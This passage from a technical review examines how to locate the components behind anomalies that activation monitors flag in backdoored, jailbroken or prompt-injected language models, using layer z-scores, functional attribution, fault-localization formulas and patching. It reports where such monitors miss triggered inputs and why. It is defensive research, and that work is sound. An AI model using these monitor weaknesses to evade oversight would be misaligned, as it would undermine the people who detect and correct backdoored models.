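Min and colleagues tested the monitor on four models with between 28 and 48 layers. They trained backdoors into each model using seven kinds of trigger and two effects, insulting the user or refusing to answer. With the monitor running, the backdoors still worked on an average of 0.7% to 4.2% of triggered inputs, depending on the model. These averages exclude two of the 56 combinations of model, trigger and effect, in which the model also misbehaved on normal inputs and about 77% of attacks succeeded. Including them raises Llama's average from 4.2% to 9.4% and Qwen2.5-14B's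 from 1.3% to 6.8%.

They also tried two threats that require no tampering with the model. Jailbreaks are prompts written to get around a model's safety training, and prompt injections are instructions hidden in material the model processes, such as an email.

| Threat | Inputs flagged, by model |
|---|---|
| Jailbreak telling the model to act as an unrestricted AI | 92–100% |
| Jailbreak with an optimized string of gibberish | 66–99% |
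| Jailbreak with milder role-play | 62–100% |
| Injected text instructions | 100% |
| Injected code, in an email | 100% |
| Injected code, in a programming question | 43–100% |

The main drawback is the false-positive rate. The target was 10%, but the actual rate was 12.5% to 15.7% in the backdoor tests, 13% to 22% for jailbreaks and 13% to 19% for injections.

For localization, the list of z-scores is more useful than D because it ranks the layers for every input with no extra computation. Each score describes what one layer did. The scores can't distinguish between the heads and MLP block inside a layer, although the same calculation would work on their outputs separately. As with the shares in the first section, a high score may only reflect an infected state that arrived from earlier layers.

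### Do different threats peak at different depths?

Min and colleagues report preliminary evidence that jailbreaks are most visible in early layers, injections in middle layers and backdoors in later ones. If this is right, the layer where a flagged input looks most anomalous might help an investigator guess the type of attack.

For backdoors, they calculated how well each layer's score alone separated triggered inputs from normal ones. They then divided each model into equal thirds and counted how often the best layer fell in each third across the 14 combinations of trigger and effect.

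| Model | Average AUROC, early / middle / late | Best layer, early / middle / late |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.68 / 0.81 / 0.82 | 3 / 7 / 4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.61 / 0.79 / 0.89 | 0 / 5 / 9 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.52 / 0.83 / 0.96 | 0 / 3 / 11 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.58 / 0.72 / 0.87 | 0 / 4 / 10 |

Late layers did best on average in every model, but only by a small margin in Llama. The best layer in Llama was usually in the middle, but ranged from layer 3 to layer 29. For one Llama trigger, a short phrase at the start of the prompt, the best layer was 28 when the trigger caused an insult and 3 when it caused a refusal. In Qwen2.5-14B, the best layer was later for insults than for refusals with six of the seven triggers.

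The monitor takes its measurements just before the model writes its first word, and the model settles on that word in its last layers. Every triggered prompt leads to the same insult or a similar refusal, which normal prompts rarely produce, so we should expect late layers to look unusual regardless of where the backdoor is stored. The peak may show where the strange reply becomes visible rather than where the trigger took effect.

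The early peak for jailbreaks probably has a similar explanation. The gibberish strings and the "unrestricted AI" prompts produced their largest deviations in layers 0 to 5, and the milder role-play in layers 3 to 12. Without any jailbreak, the harmful requests produced their largest deviations in layers 12 to 23. Min and colleagues attribute the early peak to unusual wording, which is plausible. If so, an investigator could infer from the peak that the text is odd, but not where the model's safety training failed.

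The evidence on injections is more mixed than the summary suggests. The researchers tested each type of injection on four models in two settings, for eight cases per type. Injected code had its strongest effect in the middle layers in seven cases, and at the border between the early and middle layers in the eighth. The effect of injected text peaked in the middle layers in only four cases. In the other four, which included three of the four models answering programming questions, it was strongest in the late layers.

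The three parts of the comparison also use different measures and models. For backdoors, the researchers looked for the layer with the highest AUROC in models they had fine-tuned. For jailbreaks, they looked for the largest deviation in the original models, and for injections, the largest average difference between matched prompts with and without the injection. These measures can rank layers differently. Suppose a threat raises one layer's score by 2 standard deviations on every input, and raises another's by 10 on a fifth of inputs and not at all on the rest. The average increase is 2 standard deviations in both layers, but the first has an AUROC of 0.92 and the second only 0.60.

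The Llama results show such a disagreement. Min and colleagues trained three types of classifier to recognize backdoors from the layer scores. All three gave the most weight to the third layer from the end, and one gave it 58% of the total. Yet the best single layer was in the middle third for half of the combinations. Min and colleagues take the classifier results as confirmation that late layers matter. It seems at least as likely that several layers were almost equally good, and that small differences in method determined which ranked first.

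All these depths are averages over many inputs. To use depth as a clue, an investigator would need to know how often the peak on a single flagged input falls in the expected part of the network, which the averages don't show. The layer scores also depend on the prompt being unusual in some way. On questions designed to elicit common misconceptions, the monitor barely predicted which ones a model would get wrong, and no layer's AUROC exceeded 0.62 in any of the three models tested.

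### When combining layers hides a strong signal

Combining all the layers is reasonable because the best one varies so much, but a strong signal in one layer can get lost among the normal variation in the others. In one test on Qwen2.5-14B, the prompt began with the current year, and 2024 triggered an insult. The best layer, the third from the end, separated triggered from normal inputs with an AUROC of 0.989, but the combined score missed 10% of the attacks. A monitor that used only that layer missed 2%, with almost the same false-positive rate (16% compared with 15%).

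A simplified calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose a model has 48 layers that vary independently, and the trigger puts one layer's z-score at 3 without affecting the rest. On normal inputs, the squared distance averages 48, and a threshold of 60.9 gives a 10% false-positive rate. When the trigger is present, the affected layer contributes 9 and the others contribute 47 on average, for a total of 56, which is below the threshold. The combined score would catch the attack only about 29% of the time. A monitor that used only the affected layer would need a z-score threshold of 1.3 for the same false-positive rate, so it would always catch the attack.

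The first section described the opposite situation, where weak evidence from many components adds up to near-perfect detection. Which situation applies depends on how widely the anomaly has spread, and an operator won't know this in advance. Min and colleagues compared the combined score with the third-from-last layer in all 56 combinations. These are the average percentages of attacks that got through:

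| Model | Third-from-last layer only | All layers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 9.7% | 9.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 14.2% | 0.9% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.1% | 0.7% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 8.2% | 6.8% |

The combined score is the safer choice, mainly because of Qwen2.5-7B, where the single layer missed 70% of attacks with one trigger and the combined score missed none. But the single layer sometimes did better on Llama. With another trigger, for example, it missed 0.5% of attacks while the combined score missed 30%. An operator can get some of the benefits of both by keeping the layer scores as well as the combined score. This takes no extra computation, though checking each layer against its own threshold would cause more false alarms.

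### Grouping anomalies without locating them

An attacker who controls a model's training or its inputs can manipulate scores based on activations. Lyons Keenan and colleagues therefore use the small weight changes mentioned in the first section instead of activations. They call their method functional attribution because it measures how far trusted examples can account for the model's behaviour on a new input.

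The method takes a long series of small, random steps around the trained weights, with a pull that keeps them from drifting far away. At each step, it measures the loss on every trusted input and on the test input. The correct answer to the test input is unknown, so the method uses the model's own original answer instead. Suppose the losses at five steps are:

| Input | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 | Correlation with trusted input |
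|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted picture of a plane | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | – |
| New picture of a plane | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.99 |
| Picture with a backdoor trigger | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.19 |

If the model recognizes both planes by their wings, a change that damages its wing detection will raise the loss on both. The model classifies the third picture as a plane because of the trigger instead, so the loss on that picture changes differently. An input's basic score is its average correlation with all the trusted inputs, and a low score indicates an anomaly.

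On a two-billion-parameter language model with a simple trigger, functional attribution had an AUROC of at least 0.999 at every stage of training, while the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance rose from 0.78 to 0.94 as the backdoor became more established. With a subtler trigger, a biography implying that the user was a software engineer, functional attribution scored 0.98 and the Mahalanobis distance 0.55. Functional attribution also got a perfect score on a quirky addition model, but that test was easier than Johnston's because it used only the names Alice and Bob, the trusted and test questions were equally difficult, and the method could compare all the test inputs with one another.

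Those comparisons between test inputs can also sort anomalies into groups. Lyons Keenan and colleagues trained two backdoors into one language model, ran a mixture of inputs, and mapped them so that inputs with highly correlated losses appear close together. The two kinds of triggered input formed separate clusters, away from the normal inputs. However, the two backdoors produced different replies, and the replies alone might have separated them. The quirky model is a better test, since Alice and Bob both answer only "True" or "False". Its inputs clustered first by answer and then, within each answer, by name. In an image classifier, pictures with the trigger also formed a separate cluster from normal pictures that received the same label.

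Grouping flags could help with localization even though it doesn't identify a component. Spectrum-based methods get worse when failures have several unrelated causes, so it would be useful to know which flags belong together before ranking components.

The method can't narrow the location further because every step changes all the weights at once. According to its theory, a backdoor that leaves normal performance intact should depend mostly on "flat" directions, which are combinations of weight changes that barely affect the loss on trusted inputs. Lyons Keenan and colleagues checked this on a tiny image classifier with about 12,500 weights, ranking the directions by how sensitive normal performance was to them. The top 208 directions accounted for 90% of the gradient for normal images, but reaching 90% for triggered images took the top 1,605. A direction is a kind of location, but it can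 involve weights from anywhere in the network, so knowing it doesn't identify a layer or a head.

One could use this approach to locate a component by changing the weights of one layer at a time and checking which layer's changes affect the flagged input differently from trusted ones. Lyons Keenan and colleagues mention a related technique, called susceptibilities, that attributes behaviour to parts of a model. Running time would be a problem for a live monitor. The existing method takes about 12 seconds per input on the two-billion-parameter model, compared with 0.1 seconds for the activation-based detectors, and repeating it for each of the model's 26 layers would take about five minutes per input.

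## How could a monitor's flags be turned into a ranking of components?

No published study appears to have applied a fault localization formula to the flags of a mechanistic anomaly detector, but all the parts are available and an operator could combine them with a few lines of code. An invented example can show how the ranking would work and where it could go wrong. Several studies have built something similar using known wrong answers in place of flags, and their results suggest which problems would matter in practice.

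### Turning inputs into a spectrum

Each part of a program spectrum needs a counterpart in the network:

| Program | Neural network |
|---|---|
| Test run | Input |
| Statement | Component |
| The statement ran | The component's score passed a threshold |
| The test failed | The monitor flagged the input, or someone checked the output and found it bad |
| The test passed | The monitor didn't flag the input, or the output was good |

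A substitution like this can work even when the elements aren't code. In *VoxelSBFL*, Kanwal, Valle and colleagues (2026) applied it to robots controlled by models that turn camera images and instructions into movements. They divided the space around the robot into small cubes and counted a cube as hit if the tip of the arm passed through it. They scored the cubes with 34 formulas, using 96,000 simulated attempts to pick up an object. On new attempts, the best formulas separated failures from successes with an average AUROC of 0.704, compared with 0.655 for the best alternative measure. The spectrum therefore contained information about failure, but the researchers tested only whether it could predict failures, not whether the highest-scoring cubes were where things went wrong.

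A transformer runs every component on every input, so a hit has to be defined by a threshold, as Eniser and colleagues did when they scored neurons. For example, a layer could count as hit when its z-score, as Min and colleagues calculate it, exceeds 2. The normal inputs in the spectrum should not be the ones used to compute the monitor's averages, because those inputs look more typical than new ones would and produce too few hits. To avoid this bias when setting the threshold for their combined score, Min and colleagues leave out one calibration input at a time, re-estimate the correlations between layers from the other 199, and score the input they left out.

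An input also contains many tokens, and a component has a separate activation on each. *GateWatch* (Spanioli and David, 2026) therefore uses three definitions of a hit: the component fires on the last token, fires anywhere in the text, or fires at least twice. Its components are features from a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that rewrites a layer's activations as a combination of a few active features out of many thousands. The method ranks features by how much more often they fire on one class of labelled examples than on the other, then builds small logical rules from the best ones. Across 24 classification tasks, 61% of the selected features used one of the two whole-text definitions. Rules limited to the last token and a single layer were 7.64 percentage points less accurate than a standard classifier with the same access, and giving the rules access to all tokens and layers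 closed most of that gap.

But if passing the threshold anywhere in the text counts as a hit, the threshold must be high. A neuron with an independent 3% chance of passing its threshold on each token will pass at least once in about 95% of 100-token prompts, so its row in the spectrum will be nearly all hits. The operator could instead take the neuron's highest activation in each prompt and set a threshold that only 5% of normal prompts exceed. Long prompts will still produce more hits than short ones, so the flagged and normal inputs should be of similar length.

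Some methods don't use hits. *RepTran* (2026), a paper on repairing transformers, compares how much each neuron's activation varies on inputs the model gets right and on those it gets wrong. It multiplies this difference by a measure of how strongly the neuron activates on the inputs the model gets wrong. This keeps information that a threshold would discard, but estimating a variance requires more than a few failures.

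### Forty flags and three layers

Suppose a monitor has flagged 40 inputs that contain the same backdoor trigger, and the operator compares them with 160 normal inputs. The trigger first disturbs layer 12. Layer 13 amplifies the disturbance and passes it on. Layer 30 reacts to many kinds of unusual text.

| Layer | Flagged hits (of 40) | Normal hits (of 160) | Tarantula | Ochiai | DStar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
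| 12 | 30 | 4 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 64 |
| 13 | 38 | 20 | 0.88 | 0.79 | 66 |
| 30 | 40 | 40 | 0.80 | 0.71 | 40 |

Tarantula and Ochiai rank the true source first, but DStar puts layer 13 slightly ahead. Spanioli and David use the difference between the two hit rates, which also ranks layer 13 first (0.825) and layer 12 last (0.725).

Ochiai's ranking is fragile too. Losing two of layer 12's flagged hits is enough to reverse the order, since 28 hits give a score of 0.78. If each triggered input has a 75% chance of producing a hit in layer 12, about 28% of batches of 40 will contain 28 hits or fewer. With only 24 hits, layer 12's score falls to 0.72, well below layer 13's. If the layer's anomaly scores follow a normal distribution, that drop would occur if the trigger pushed layer 12 to 2.2 standard deviations above its usual value instead of 2.6.

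Ochiai and DStar lower a line's score when failing tests skip it, which is right for a program with a single defect. In the network, however, layer 12 contributed to all 40 flagged outputs, but its anomaly score stayed below the threshold on ten of them. The formulas count those ten outputs as evidence that layer 12 is not the source. This favours later layers, where the disturbance may be larger and easier to measure.

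Tarantula ignores failing runs without a hit, so it would still rank layer 12 first with 24 hits. The Importance score, which Liblit and colleagues designed for crash reports, uses a logarithm to reduce the penalty for those runs and would also keep layer 12 ahead, by 0.75 to 0.62. The choice of formula can therefore change which component ranks first, though one invented example can't show which formula is best for networks. Hashemifar and colleagues found that Tarantula and Ochiai also selected different sets of neurons in real image classifiers, particularly in convolutional networks.

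Another option is to give a layer a hit only if its score is unusual given the scores of earlier layers. Suppose the z-scores of layers 12 and 13 have a correlation of 0.9 on normal inputs, and both are 3 on a flagged input. Layer 13 is then only 0.7 standard deviations above the value predicted from layer 12, so it gets no hit. *Root Cause Analysis of Measurement and Mechanistic Anomalies* (Suhr, Kaltenpoth and Vreeken, 2026) develops a related idea for causal models outside neural networks. The method looks for where the data-generating process has changed, and distinguishes this from a normal value that was recorded incorrectly. A trained network's weights don't change between inputs, so strictly speaking no layer departs from its usual process. A layer can only be unusual relative to a statistical model of its behavior on trusted inputs, and that model may be wrong about how layer 13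 responds to a disturbance absent from those inputs.

### One flag is not enough

With a single flagged input, as with a single failing test, Tarantula, Ochiai and DStar all rank the components that registered a hit in the same order. Each score depends only on p, the number of normal inputs on which the component also registered a hit, and falls as p rises. Ochiai, for example, becomes 1 / √(1 + p). If layers 12, 13 and 30 all have hits on the flagged input, and have 4, 20 and 40 hits on normal inputs, their Ochiai scores are 0.45, 0.22 and 0.16.

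This ranking adds nothing to an ordinary anomaly score, which already measures how rarely a component behaves this way on normal inputs. It also loses information, because a z-score of 2.1 and a z-score of 9 both count as one hit. If the operator has set each threshold so that the same share of normal inputs exceeds it, p is equal for all components and every component with a hit gets the same rank.

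The spectrum becomes useful when several flags share a cause. Suppose a model has 348,160 neurons, and each irrelevant one registers a hit on 1% of inputs, independently of the others. On average, about 3,500 irrelevant neurons will register a hit on a single flagged input, about 35 on both of two flagged inputs, and fewer than one on all three of three. Real neurons are correlated, and the relevant ones will sometimes fail to register a hit, so three flags would rarely be enough. But the calculation shows why a small batch of flags rules out many more irrelevant neurons than a single flag does.

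An operator with only one flagged input could try to produce more by editing it. If the operator made many variants, each with a random half of the words deleted, a one-word trigger would remain in about half of them. The operator could then compare the variants that the monitor still flags with those that it doesn't. Both groups would have the same topic and style, which should remove many irrelevant differences. But text with half its words missing is itself abnormal, so the monitor may flag variants for that reason.

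### When the verdict comes from the same activations

In software fault localization, a separate check of the program's output decides whether a test passes or fails. A monitor may compute its flags from the same activations that determine which components count as hit, and using those flags to rank the components would then be circular.

In an extreme case, a monitor flags every input on which at least one of 20 layers passes its threshold, and the operator uses the same thresholds to define hits. Suppose the monitor processes 1,000 harmless inputs, and each layer passes its threshold on 0.5% of them by chance. The monitor will flag about 95 inputs. Because any hit causes a flag, every hit will be on a flagged input, and Tarantula will give all 20 layers the maximum score of 1.00 even though nothing is wrong with any of them.

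When a monitor combines all the layers into one score, the connection is weaker but remains, because a layer that fluctuates a lot will both raise flags and collect hits on the flagged inputs. The problem gets worse when attacks are rare. If 1% of inputs contain a trigger and the monitor catches nearly all of them, with a false-positive rate of 15% (typical of the backdoor tests by Min and colleagues), 10,000 inputs will produce about 99 correct flags and 1,485 false ones. A batch of 40 flags would include two or three real attacks, and the ranking would mostly reflect which layers are noisiest on harmless text.

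One remedy is to take the verdict from a different source. Kanwal and colleagues use the success criterion of the robot's task, which doesn't depend on the path of the arm. For a language model, a person or another program could check the outputs for flagged inputs and keep only the inputs whose outputs are bad. This won't work for anomalies that leave the output looking normal, as in the diamond example. The operator could also combine two detectors. For example, flags from the functional attribution method of Lyons Keenan and colleagues could serve as verdicts for hits calculated from activations.

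A precaution that takes less compute is to recalculate the flag for each component, leaving out that component's score. A layer that fluctuated by itself could then no longer cause the flag that counts against it. But a fluctuation that spreads through the residual stream would also raise the scores of later layers, so the flag would remain.

### A ranking based on checked answers

The closest real example gets its verdicts by checking the model's answers, so they aren't circular. In *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) tested GPT-2 small on 300 sentences in which one person gives something to another. The model had to supply the recipient's name and failed on 61 sentences. The researchers recorded 24,576 SAE features at the input to layer 8 and looked for those that differed most between failures and successes.

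Moghadasi and Ghaderi ranked features by the difference in average activation. Their top feature was active on 42 of the 61 failures and only 3 of the 239 successes, which would give it an Ochiai score of 0.80 and a Tarantula score of 0.98. Recording only whether the feature was active would have lost almost no predictive power, since its activation predicted failure with an AUROC of 0.839 and the counts alone give 0.838.

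An automatic labelling tool had described the feature as responding to cryptographic keys. The sentences used eight different objects, including "the keys". The model failed on 42 of the 45 sentences about keys and on 19 of the other 255. The ranking had therefore found a feature that detects a word that was common among the failures. Switching the feature off didn't help, as the model then got two of the 45 sentences about keys right instead of three. When the researchers generated new sentences with four other random seeds, the model still failed on at least 75% of those about keys, but a different feature ranked first each time.

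A monitor's flags could easily mislead an operator in the same way. If most of the flagged inputs are invoices and most of the normal ones are emails, components that respond to invoices will get high scores. Choosing normal inputs that resemble the flagged ones reduces this problem. Nourbakhsh, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence*, screened components directly. They gave two small Gemma models multiple-choice questions in three formats, with the answers in four orders. They then measured how much each SAE feature depended on the format, the letter of the correct answer, the order of the answers, or properties of the text such as its length and topic. A feature failed the screen if it ranked in the top 20% on any of these four measures.

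Of the features chosen by an adapted version of HalluSAE, an earlier method for predicting wrong answers, 95.5% failed the screen. This is weaker evidence against these features than it first appears, because the screen is strict. If the four measures were independent, 59% of all features would fail in any one setting. When the anomaly is a backdoor, the screen might also discard a neuron that is part of it, because a neuron that responds to the trigger word depends entirely on the wording.

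### Flags with different causes

Suppose now that 20 of the 40 flags come from a backdoor that disturbs layer 12, and the other 20 from jailbreaks that disturb layer 4. Each of these layers has hits on 18 of the 20 inputs from the attack that disturbs it, one of the other 20 flagged inputs, and four normal inputs. Layer 30 reacts to both kinds of attack and has the same counts as before.

| Layer | Flagged hits | Normal hits | Ochiai, all flags | Ochiai, backdoor flags only |
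|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 19 | 4 | 0.63 | 0.10 |
| 12 | 19 | 4 | 0.63 | 0.86 |
| 30 | 40 | 40 | 0.71 | 0.58 |

With the flags mixed together, Ochiai ranks layer 30 first, although neither attack started there, because each true source appears normal on half the flagged inputs. If the operator first separates the two kinds of input, for example with the clusters that Lyons Keenan and colleagues produce, layer 12 scores well above the other layers for the backdoor, and layer 4 does for the jailbreaks.

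Liblit and colleagues discard the runs covered by the top-ranked element and then rank again. This elimination step might replace clustering, but the result depends on which element comes first. Ochiai ranks layer 30 first, and discarding every input with a hit there removes all 40 flagged inputs and leaves nothing to rank. The Importance score gives layers 4 and 12 about 0.70 each and layer 30 only 0.46. If the operator starts with layer 12 instead, discarding the inputs with hits there leaves 21 flagged inputs, nearly all of them jailbreaks, and layer 4's Ochiai score rises to about 0.8.

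Moghadasi and Ghaderi effectively took one elimination step when they removed the 45 sentences about keys and repeated their analysis. In the full set, 146 features differed significantly between failures and successes. Only five did in the remaining 255 sentences, and the researchers could not explain the other failures. This isn't surprising, since only 19 failures were left and they may have had several causes. Elimination uses up flags quickly, so a monitor would need to collect many before a second or third cause could be detected.

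### Layers, heads, neurons or features

The operator also has to decide what to rank. GPT-2 small has 12 layers, 144 attention heads and 36,864 MLP neurons, and the SAE that Moghadasi and Ghaderi used has 24,576 features for a single layer. Even the right layer leaves millions of weights to search. Ranking neurons gives a more specific location but many more chances to be wrong. Kanwal and colleagues faced the same choice with their robots. Smaller cubes gave a more precise location but fewer visits to each cube, and cube size affected which formulas did best.

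Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026), in *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, survey the units that interpretability researchers use and propose criteria for choosing between them. If the aim is to locate a behaviour, the chosen units should make up as little of the network as possible, account for the behaviour on a wide range of inputs, and be involved in little else. Whether a person can understand what the units do matters less. These criteria conflict, since the whole network accounts for the behaviour on every input but is neither small nor specific to that behaviour.

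Small units such as neurons produce many coincidental matches with the monitor's flags. If an irrelevant neuron registers a hit on 1% of inputs, it has a 6.6% chance of at least one hit on 40 flagged inputs and none on 160 normal ones. Tarantula gives every such neuron the maximum score. At that rate, about 23,000 irrelevant neurons among the 348,160 in Gemma 3 4B would tie for first place, ahead of any relevant neuron with even one hit on a normal input. Ochiai handles these coincidences much better, although it was the less reliable formula for layer 12. It would give a neuron with one flagged hit and no normal ones a score of only 0.16.

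*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) compares this danger to a brain-scanning experiment in which researchers showed a dead salmon photographs of people. A standard analysis found "active" regions in the salmon's brain because it tested many regions without correcting for the number of tests. The paper reports that interpretability methods can likewise produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. A simple check for a spectrum is to reassign the 40 flags at random among the 200 inputs, rank the components again, and repeat this many times. If the real top score is no higher than the top scores from shuffled flags, it could be due to chance. Shuffling would not have exposed the problem with the keys, however, because the association between that word and failure was real.

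Even when a group of neurons is informative, the order within it may be arbitrary. In *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026) asked Gemma 3 4B each question ten times and kept the questions that it always got right or always got wrong. For each of three datasets, they trained a classifier to tell the two kinds of question apart using as few neurons as possible. The classifiers chose 22 neurons in total, but 19 of these had a correlation above 0.7 with a neuron that was left out. On the trivia dataset, retraining on resampled data gave lists with an average overlap of 0.47, so two lists of ten would share about six neurons. A classifier that spread its weight over all the neurons ranked at most a quarter of the chosen neurons among its top picks. A spectrum would give such closely related neurons similar rows and similar scores, so it would be safer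 to report them as a group than to single one out.

The case for ranking neurons has become stronger in 2026. Until recently, many researchers would have advised against it because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, a problem SAE features were supposed to solve. In January, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reported that describing a model's computation takes no more MLP neurons than SAE features. In October, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, 2026) estimated that about 90% of neuron "poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation) in one open model, Qwen3-32B, have one main job, and another 7% have two related jobs. An operator who accepts this should count positive and negative hits separately, because a threshold on the activation's size, regardless of sign, would mix two different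 jobs.

In a companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) found that neurons have most of their influence when their activation is above its 97th percentile or below its 3rd. In the model they studied, setting the weakest 92.2% of activations to zero on each pass raised the loss by only 2.9%. The 3rd and 97th percentiles are reasonable starting thresholds for hits on a single token, but they would be far too loose for hits anywhere in a long text.

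In November, Anthropic published a similar reassessment, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), which looked at both what makes each neuron fire and what it adds to the residual stream. In about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B adds the name "John" both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. If the flagged inputs were about hacking and the normal ones included Bible questions, this neuron would have hits in both groups and a mediocre score. Its hits are easier to interpret from the name it adds than from the subjects of the texts.

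Shone and Dunlap also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually takes changes to many neurons. If backdoors are similar, the top neuron would be only a small part of the mechanism, however clear its role. The number of neurons involved also grows with model size. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons per token each of 23 open models needs to keep its predictions almost unchanged. Larger models need a smaller share of their neurons (21.5% in the largest Gemma 3 model and 37.9% in the smallest), but the largest Gemma 3 model still needs about 20 times as many neurons as the smallest.

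Neurons are more practical for a monitor than SAE features because they are already part of the model. An SAE needs separate training for each layer, and one trained on the original model may have no feature for a behaviour that an attacker added later. There is evidence that neurons are easier to understand than researchers thought, but this doesn't solve the statistical problems, because a clearly labelled neuron can reach the top of the ranking by coincidence as easily as an obscure one.

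A reasonable compromise is to rank the layers first, then rank heads and neurons only within the most suspicious layers. Three layers of Gemma 3 4B contain 30,720 neurons, less than a tenth of the total, so fewer neurons can score highly by chance. Because layer scores tend to favour layers downstream of the source, the search should also include a few layers before the top-ranked one.

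## Is the component that looks anomalous the one that causes the behaviour?

A ranking built from a monitor's flags lists components that might contribute to the behaviour. To test whether one does, researchers have to change it and see whether the output changes. They have several ways of doing this in language models, most of which resemble a debugging method. In models where the cause was known because it had been deliberately planted, the components with the most influence on the output were often some distance from where the anomaly began, and some of them were functioning normally.

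### Copying activations between runs

Activation patching needs two inputs that differ only in the feature of interest. Take the model from the first section, whose backdoor makes it approve any invoice containing a certain odd word. An experimenter runs it on a triggered invoice and on a copy in which an ordinary word replaces the odd one, and saves the activations from the second run. The experimenter then reruns the triggered invoice, overwrites one component's activation with its saved value, and lets the later layers recompute. Let M be the model's score for "approve" minus its score for "reject". The effect of component c is

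effect(c) = M(triggered run with c's normal activation) − M(triggered run)

Suppose M is 4 on the triggered invoice and −1 on the normal one. A component that lowers M to −1 accounts for the whole difference, and one that lowers it to 3 accounts for a fifth of it.

The experimenter can also copy activations in the other direction, from the triggered run into the normal one, and may get a different result. If two heads both carry the trigger's signal and either is enough for an approval, restoring one head's normal activation in the triggered run changes nothing, so both heads seem irrelevant. But copying either head's triggered activation into the normal run produces an approval, so both seem decisive. If the approval needs both heads, the results are reversed.

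Activation patching resembles delta debugging, except that most experiments test one component at a time instead of narrowing down groups of components. Ablation is closer to mutation, because removing a head's output on every input is like deleting a line of code and rerunning the tests.

Testing components separately takes a number of runs proportional to n × k, for n inputs and k components (*Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, 2025). With 40 flagged inputs, that is 5,760 runs for the 144 heads of GPT-2 small and about 14 million for the neurons of Gemma 3 4B.

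### Testing one connection

Activation patching measures a component's total effect, which includes the resulting changes in later components. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, distinguish this from the direct effect, which counts only what the component itself adds to the final residual stream. They measure the direct effect by holding later components at their original values.

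Path patching applies the same idea to any route through the network. It changes what component A sends to component B and leaves every other route from A alone:

effect(A → B) = M(triggered run in which B receives A's normal output) − M(triggered run)

This is possible because the residual stream is a sum. The experimenter subtracts A's triggered output from B's input, adds A's normal output, and recomputes B and everything after it. In the last section's example, where the trigger disturbed layer 12 and layer 13 amplified the disturbance, restoring either layer might stop the behaviour. Restoring only what layer 12 sends to layer 13 would show whether layer 13's high anomaly score came from layer 12. This is like checking one link in a cause-effect chain when debugging software. But GPT-2 small has about 11,300 pairs of components (attention heads and MLP blocks) in which one can feed the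 other, so testing every pair takes about 70 times as many runs as testing each component once.

### Estimating the effects from gradients

Attribution patching avoids most of these runs by assuming that the output responds to each component in a straight line. If a is the component's activation in the triggered run and a′ its activation in the normal run, then

effect(c) ≈ (a′ − a) · ∂M/∂a

The gradient ∂M/∂a is the rate at which M changes as the activation changes. One backward pass calculates it for every component, so the analysis takes two forward passes and one backward pass per pair of inputs, as *AtP* (2024) explains. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) uses the same formula to estimate the effects of connections, with the same number of passes. The method approximates testing every difference by itself, but takes little compute. It has no exact counterpart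 in debugging because most programs have no gradients.

The approximation can fail badly when a signal is strong. Suppose M rises by 4 as a component's activation goes from 0 to 1, and doesn't change as the activation increases further. The activation is 3 on the triggered input and 0 on the normal one. Restoring the activation to 0 would lower M by 4, but the gradient at 3 is zero, so the estimated effect is zero.

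One solution is to average the gradient over several points between the two activations. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) uses ten steps, with zero as the baseline. In the example, three of ten evenly spaced points would fall on the slope, giving an estimate of −3.6. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) instead uses one additional gradient calculation to correct for curvature, which it finds to be the main source of error. That correction wouldn't help in the example, because the curve is flat around the starting point.

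A third option is to measure a few components exactly. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) reports that four components in GPT-2 accounted for 80% of the total error, and that the components with large errors on one set of prompts also had large errors on another. An operator could therefore find the unreliable components in advance and patch only those exactly.

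| Method | What changes | Closest debugging method | Cost for n inputs and k components |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ablation | a component's output, set to zero or an average | mutation | about n × k runs |
| Activation patching | an activation, copied from another run | delta debugging, one difference at a time | about n × k runs |
| Path patching | what one component sends to another | checking a link in a cause-effect chain | up to about n × k²/2 runs |
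| Attribution patching | nothing, since gradients estimate the effect | a cheap approximation to delta debugging | about 3n passes |

### When there is no matching input

A live monitor flags an input but doesn't supply a normal version of it. An operator who knew the trigger could replace it with something harmless, but the trigger is usually unknown at this point. The operator could try replacing random words until the monitor stops flagging the input. Replacing words is better than deleting them because it keeps positions in the edited text aligned with those in the original.

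Otherwise, the operator needs another source for the replacement activation. Zero is the simplest choice, and the component's average on the trusted set is a common one. *AtP* excludes both because the model may never produce those values. The operator could also copy the activation from a random trusted input, which is called resampling. This gives realistic values, but the result depends on which input the operator picks. McGrath and colleagues used 15 replacement prompts for each test and found substantial variation between them.

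Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, show how much the choice matters. They gave four language models pairs of statements, one true and one false, that were otherwise the same. If a neuron's activation is a on the true statement and a′ on the false one, with a midpoint of m, then setting it to a value v gives a "dose" of

λ = 2(m − v) / (a′ − a)

For the true statement, a dose of 1 leaves the neuron as it was, 0 removes the difference between true and false, and −1 gives the neuron the value it has on the false statement. Here are the doses for two invented pairs, assuming that the neuron's average over the whole dataset is 4.5:

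| Activation on true and false statements | Dose when set to 0 | Dose when set to the average |
|---|---|---|
| 5 and 3 | −4 | 0.5 |
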